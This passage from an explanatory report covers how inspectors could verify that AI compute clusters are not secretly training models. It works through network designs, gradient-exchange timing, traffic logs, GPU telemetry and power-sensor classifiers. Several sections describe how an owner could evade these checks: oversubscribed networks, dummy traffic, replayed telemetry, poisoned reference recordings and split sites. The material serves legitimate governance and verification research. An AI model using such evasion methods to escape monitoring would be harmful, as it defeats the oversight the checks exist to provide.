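Lucid Computing regards a further requirement, that each group do nothing except answer inference requests, as the greatest burden on operators. A program outside the group has to run any web search or code the model calls for and submit the result as a new request. Engineers could no longer install software freely, debug a model interactively or connect a group directly to a database. The company expects ordinary text services to adapt with modest changes, but research and fine-tuning would have to move elsewhere.

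The equipment should be cheap compared with the accelerators. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could deploy a basic software monitor in a couple of person-weeks. An agreement between rival states would also need inspectors, cameras and secure enclosures, and Scher and Thiergart note that physical security could be expensive.

### Why a fixed group size may not last

A group has to be large enough to hold one replica of the largest permitted model. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that around ten chips could hold some of the best models, but they chose groups of 128 for efficiency. Serving groups have since grown. DeepSeek used 144 GPUs for decode alone, and Google's TPU 8i inference pods have up to 1,152 chips. If an agreement fixed the group size at 72, operators might be unable to serve later models efficiently.

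Larger groups can also do more training without using the outside link. At the training speed that Lucid Computing assumes, a single rack could do the computation needed to train Covenant-72B in about 19 days. The cap would have no effect on such a run, though the run would not produce a frontier model.

Memory makes the trade-off worse. A TPU 8i pod with 1,024 active chips has about 295 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the data structures needed to train a model of up to 18 trillion weights at 16 bytes per weight. The 60-trillion-weight model that would fill 36 racks in Lucid Computing's example would fill only two such pods. Most of the traffic that the caps obstruct in that example would then stay inside the groups.

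The parties could allow large groups only for operators who show they need them, or require closer monitoring of those groups. They would also have to review the limits with each generation of hardware and models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists the right group size and bandwidth limit among the open research questions.

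## Judging a cluster from its network: a worked example

Suppose an inspector has to judge a site with 16,384 accelerators, as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 run. They sit in 2,048 servers of eight, and the owner says that the site only serves models. The back-end network could have one of three designs:

- Design A gives every accelerator a 400 Gb/s NIC and connects them all through a non-blocking network.
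- Design B gives every accelerator the same NIC, but the network is non-blocking only within islands of 256 accelerators. Between islands, the oversubscription is 16:1, so each accelerator gets 25 Gb/s when all of them send to other islands at once.
- Design C gives each server a single 400 Gb/s NIC, or 50 Gb/s per accelerator, and connects the servers through a non-blocking network.

An inspector who only counts NICs would find 16,384 in both A and B but 2,048 in C, so C would look least suited to training.

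### How long the gradient exchange takes

Suppose the owner secretly trains a model with 671 billion weights, splitting the cluster into 64 replicas of 256 accelerators each. At 2 bytes per weight, the gradients take 1,342 gigabytes, so each accelerator in a replica holds 5.24 gigabytes of them. By the all-reduce formula, each sends about twice that, 10.5 gigabytes, per step. The table assumes 10 seconds of computation per step, links that deliver their rated speed, and no overlap between computation and communication.

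| Design | Installed bandwidth per accelerator | Full-bandwidth domain | Bandwidth available for gradients | Time to exchange gradients | Share of the step spent idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 Gb/s | 16,384 | 400 Gb/s | 0.2 s | 2% |
| B | 400 Gb/s | 256 | 25 Gb/s | 3.4 s | 25% |
| C | 50 Gb/s | 16,384 | 50 Gb/s | 1.7 s | 14% |

Design C has an eighth as many NICs as B but finishes the exchange in half the time, because B is limited by the links between its islands. Smaller replicas would not help in B. If an island held several, its accelerators could first add up their gradients locally, but the island would still have to exchange one full set of gradients with the other islands.

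Even with no overlap between the exchange and computation, B would train at about three-quarters of full speed. Overlap would recover much of the lost speed. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so it would last almost 7 of the 10 seconds of computation, and most of the 3.4-second exchange could run during that time. Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical opponent would accept a 20% rise in training costs, which allows 2 seconds of waiting for every 10 seconds of computation. To stay within that limit, the owner of B would have to overlap about 40% of the exchange with computation.

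Meta trains on a network of the same general type as B, but oversubscribed only 2.8:1. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta keeps each replica inside one zone or building and sends only gradients over the longer, oversubscribed links. Normal steps take about 20 seconds, twice as long as in the example. Steps of that length would reduce B's idle share to 14%.

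Hardware failures wasted far more of Meta's training time than that. At around 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurred every 18 minutes and restarting the whole job took 10 minutes, so the GPUs trained only 44% of the time. Letting the other replicas continue while one recovered raised that share to 80%. A developer who faces losses this large might well accept a slower network to save money or avoid attention.

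### Where the assumptions fail

The gradient data could be larger. Summing gradients in 4-byte numbers would double all three times, to 6.7 seconds for B.

Step length depends on the model. Ten seconds is realistic for a dense model, in which every token uses all the weights. Llama 3 405B took about 6 seconds per step on the same number of GPUs, and a dense model with 671 billion weights would take about 10 with the same batch size. DeepSeek-V3 also has 671 billion weights, but it is an MoE model and does much less arithmetic per token. 16,384 GPUs would finish the computation for its batch of 63 million tokens in about 2.5 seconds at DeepSeek's training speed per GPU. Without overlap, a step would take 5.9 seconds in B and 2.7 in A, so training would take more than twice as long in B. The owner could reduce the difference with larger batches or less frequent exchanges.

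The most important assumption is that all other traffic stays inside an island or on the scale-up links. This is easy to arrange in B, because a replica of 256 accelerators fills exactly one island, where each accelerator has 400 Gb/s. That would be enough for DeepSeek's expert traffic in training, which is up to 125 Gb/s per GPU.

This assumption doesn't hold for Design C, which has no fast islands larger than a server and spreads each replica over 32 servers. If the owner spread experts over eight servers, as DeepSeek did, each accelerator would have to send up to 39 gigabytes per step for the same batch of 63 million tokens. At 50 Gb/s, that would take about 6 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds of computation.

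The owner of C could still rearrange the work. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, so each of the 32 servers could hold about two layers with all their experts. Expert traffic would then stay on NVLink, and the servers would pass only activations along a pipeline of 32 stages. By a rough estimate, each server would send 28 gigabytes of activations and their gradients per step, which takes about 0.6 seconds. The pipeline also adds idle time, because the last server must wait until the first micro-batch has passed through the other 31. With 240 micro-batches per step, the idle time is 31 ÷ (240 + 31), or about 11%. Altogether, training might take up to twice as long as in A.

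LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer used to train the model in *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, is a real system close to C. It has 100 Gb/s for each device that the software treats as an accelerator. But Poro is a twentieth the size of the model in this example.

An owner who wanted to serve large MoE models would probably choose B over C. An island of 256 has room for DeepSeek's 176-GPU serving unit. The decode GPUs in that unit send an estimated 150 Gb/s each, three times what C provides. B therefore makes sense for inference, and its owner could also train on it with a moderate loss of speed.

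### How much the network should change an estimate

The value of a sign depends on how much more often it occurs with training than with inference. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of training clusters with the network ÷ share of inference clusters with the network

A ratio of 1 means the network gives no information about whether the cluster is used for training or inference. To apply the ratio, an analyst estimates the odds of training before looking at the network, then multiplies those odds by the ratio.

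The rates in this example are invented, since nobody has published real ones. Suppose that 30% of clusters are for training and the rest are for inference. Suppose that 95% of training clusters have one fast NIC per accelerator, but only 10% of inference clusters do, as might have been true when most served models fit into one server. A training cluster is then 9.5 times as likely as an inference cluster to have such a network (95 ÷ 10). Finding one multiplies the odds that a cluster is for training by 9.5, from 0.43 (30 to 70) to 4.1, which is a probability of 80%.

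Now suppose that 70% of inference clusters have the network because operators serve MoE models or buy the vendor's standard design. The ratio falls to 95 ÷ 70 = 1.4, and the probability of training is 37%, barely above the 30% the analyst started with. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 clusters.

| Invented share of inference clusters with the network | Training clusters with it | Inference clusters with it | Probability of training if the network is present | Probability of training if it is absent |
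|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 285 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 80% | 2% |
| 70% | 285 of 300 | 490 of 700 | 37% | 7% |

The absence of the network remains informative in both cases, assuming that only 5% of training clusters lack it. That assumption would no longer hold if low-communication training became common.

An analyst may multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent among clusters with the same use. NICs and switches are usually not independent, because an owner who orders the vendor's standard design gets both. Counting them as separate evidence would exaggerate the result.

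The rates also have to describe owners like the one under suspicion. An owner who knows that inspectors look for a large non-blocking network can build B and accept slower training. If enough owners who train in secret do this, a non-blocking network no longer distinguishes them from honest operators.

### What each source of evidence can show

Inspectors and analysts have four main sources of evidence about the network, and each covers only some of the four quantities.

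| Source | Installed bandwidth per accelerator | Full-bandwidth domain | Traffic carried | Traffic allowed by a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Likely value, if all the parts went to one site | Rough limits, from numbers of switches and cables | Nothing | At most, that the owner bought limiting devices |
| Declarations | The owner's claim | The owner's claim | The owner's claim, for comparison with measurements | The owner's claim |
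| On-site inspection | Number and speed of NICs | Cabling on the day of the visit | Little, without measurements | Settings of the device and a search for other paths |
| Traffic measurement | A lower limit, from the highest rate recorded | A lower limit, from the largest group seen sending at full rate | Full record for the links measured | Whether the measured links stayed below the cap |

An analyst could tell C from the others by the 2,048 NICs in its purchase records. Telling A from B would require the orders for switches and cables. Each island of 256 needs 256 uplinks of 400 Gb/s in A but only 16 in B, for a total of 16,384 in A and 1,024 in B. An inspector could count those cables on site. The owner could later convert B into A by adding 15,360 cables and the switches to connect them, so inspectors would have to return or leave cameras behind.

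A declaration gives inspectors something specific to test, though it proves nothing by itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that cloud companies could ask customers what they are running and use the answers as a reference when classifying the work.

Declarations become more useful when inspectors can check a random sample. Cankaya and colleagues propose devices that compute a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data center. The inspectors later choose some of these records, and the owner has to show in a secure facility that the declared work produces exactly that data. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

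1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records the site produces. These devices monitor the front-end network, so they would make it hard to take a secretly trained model out of the building through the monitored links, but they would not directly prevent the training. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding devices on the back-end network to capture the data that accelerators exchange during the computation.

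Recording everything on the back-end network is impractical. One 400 Gb/s NIC at full speed would fill a one-terabyte drive in 20 seconds, and A has 16,384 of these NICs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes sampling the traffic at random or processing it in real time. It recommends tapping NICs or switches, because tapping NVLink or the connection between a chip and its memory would be very difficult.

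### Reading training from traffic records

Much smaller records can reveal a training job. Many operators already log which machines exchanged data, when, and how much, without storing the content. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used such logs to find slow training jobs on a commercial platform whose customers don't disclose their settings.

The software first groups the GPUs that exchange data with each other, then merges groups that use the same servers. Pauses between transfers show where one training step ends and the next begins. Within a step, pipeline transfers between two GPUs all have the same size, while gradient exchanges have several sizes. From one minute of logs, the software found 19 training jobs in a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the platform's engineers confirmed this result by hand. For five jobs on 1,024 GPUs each, it correctly identified every connection as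 pipeline or data-parallel traffic.

This is strong evidence that ordinary training leaves a recognizable pattern in traffic logs. But the platform was for training, so the software never had to distinguish a training job from a large MoE model serving users. The customers also had no reason to hide what they were doing.

An inspector at the example site would need to know the timing of the traffic as well as its volume. In A, gradients average about 8 Gb/s per accelerator, while KV caches for ordinary chat averaged about 5 Gb/s at DeepSeek's production rate, so the averages are too close to tell the two uses apart. But the gradient exchange involves all 64 replicas at once and repeats at every step, whereas each KV transfer goes from one replica to another, at times that depend on when requests arrive.

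An owner could try to hide the rhythm with dummy traffic. In A this would slow the training very little, because gradients use only 2% of the NICs' capacity. In B it would slow the training further, because the links between islands are already busy for much of each step.

### Why the hardware cannot settle the question

The network in A is the same whether the accelerators train a model or serve one. The owner can switch between the two by loading different software, as operators with shared fleets do. Installed hardware therefore limits how a site can be used, but only evidence about its operation can show which of the possible uses is under way.

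Scher and Thiergart use the two kinds of evidence at different stages. Inspectors first exclude sites that could not support a large training run, then monitor the rest. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training weakens the first stage, because several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model together. All three designs in the example would need monitoring.

There, an owner can record what each chip did and show, even with imperfect monitoring, that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. If inspectors can confirm how the example site used 95% of its accelerator time, repeating 54 days of work by all 16,384 accelerators in the remaining 5% would take 1,080 days, or almost three years. A smaller forbidden run could still fit in that 5%.

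### Classifying work from the accelerators' own readings

Monitoring each accelerator does not require measuring the network. NVIDIA's GPUs continuously report nine readings, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the data rate over PCIe. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a classifier that uses these readings, taken once a second, to detect whether a GPU is being used for training. The readings do not include model weights or users' data.

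Its developers, Rahman and Tajdari, collected data from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, about 117 GPU-hours in total. In cross-validation, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It correctly identified 98.9% of training samples and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others as training.

They then tried to defeat the classifier with 20 families of tricks, such as pausing, slowing the chip or mixing training with inference. For each family, they trained it on the other 19 and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 95.2% against tricks designed without knowledge of the classifier. Against attackers who had studied its inner workings, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The hardest case was LoRA fine-tuning spread thinly among inference.

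A reading flagged as training has a likelihood ratio of 98.9 ÷ 3.1, or about 32, which raises an inspector's estimate of the probability that the cluster is training from 30% to 93%. An unflagged reading lowers it from 30% to 0.5%. If the owner uses a trick that the classifier detects only 43% of the time, an unflagged reading should lower the estimate only to about 20%.

False alarms would be a serious problem at a large site. If the 3.1% rate held for 16,384 accelerators serving models, the classifier would flag about 500 of them in any one sample. An inspector could look for large groups flagged together, since a training run uses thousands of accelerators. But the experiments used servers with at most eight GPUs and did not include models served across many servers.

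The results also depend on accurate readings, but the owner controls the software that reports them and could replay old readings from permitted work. Preventing this would require protected hardware and signed reports.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoid the problem by clamping a current sensor around a GPU's power cables. The inspector owns the sensor, so the owner of the GPU cannot forge its output with software. In 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign was the optimizer's weight update, which mostly moves data in memory and causes a short dip in power.

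The four tricks that Gargiulo and Kulp tried for hiding training from the sensor reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, a bigger slowdown than design B's network would cause in the 10-second example. Thinly spread LoRA was again the hardest to detect, with detection rates of 48% to 88%, until they added a rule specifically for detecting the dip, which raised detection to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected training without needing examples of it. He recorded the current of a GPU doing its declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. This method caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 16,384 accelerators would produce about 1,900 false alarms an hour, though the rate is very rough because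 it is based on a single false alarm.

The method depends on a clean reference recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold with 340 five-second samples of declared work. Adding 18 samples of training to them reduced detection of one form of hidden training to zero and caused no alarms on declared work. An owner who trained a model while inspectors made the recording could therefore disable the check without the inspectors noticing.

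Both current-sensor studies used a single H200 GPU, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. The studies show that training can be recognized without network data, but a system for thousands of accelerators in many servers would still need testing.

### Sites that nobody has declared

All of this evidence except purchase records requires access to a known site. Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, *How to Catch a GPU*, divides enforcing an agreement into three problems: keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. Network caps and inspections address only the first problem.

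The search for hidden chips will probably fail first as violations require less computing. Satellites can usually find sites with about 10,000 H100 GPUs, which draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment, though this figure rests on a single analysis. A site with 1,000 GPUs can use the same type of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 GPUs fit into a 12-meter container.

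If the accelerators in the example were H100s, the site would draw about 16 megawatts and be hard to hide. But the owner could divide them among 16 buildings, each with 1,024 accelerators drawing about 1 megawatt, and use low-communication training between them. Each building might look like an ordinary business from above, and none would need a large back-end network. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centers.
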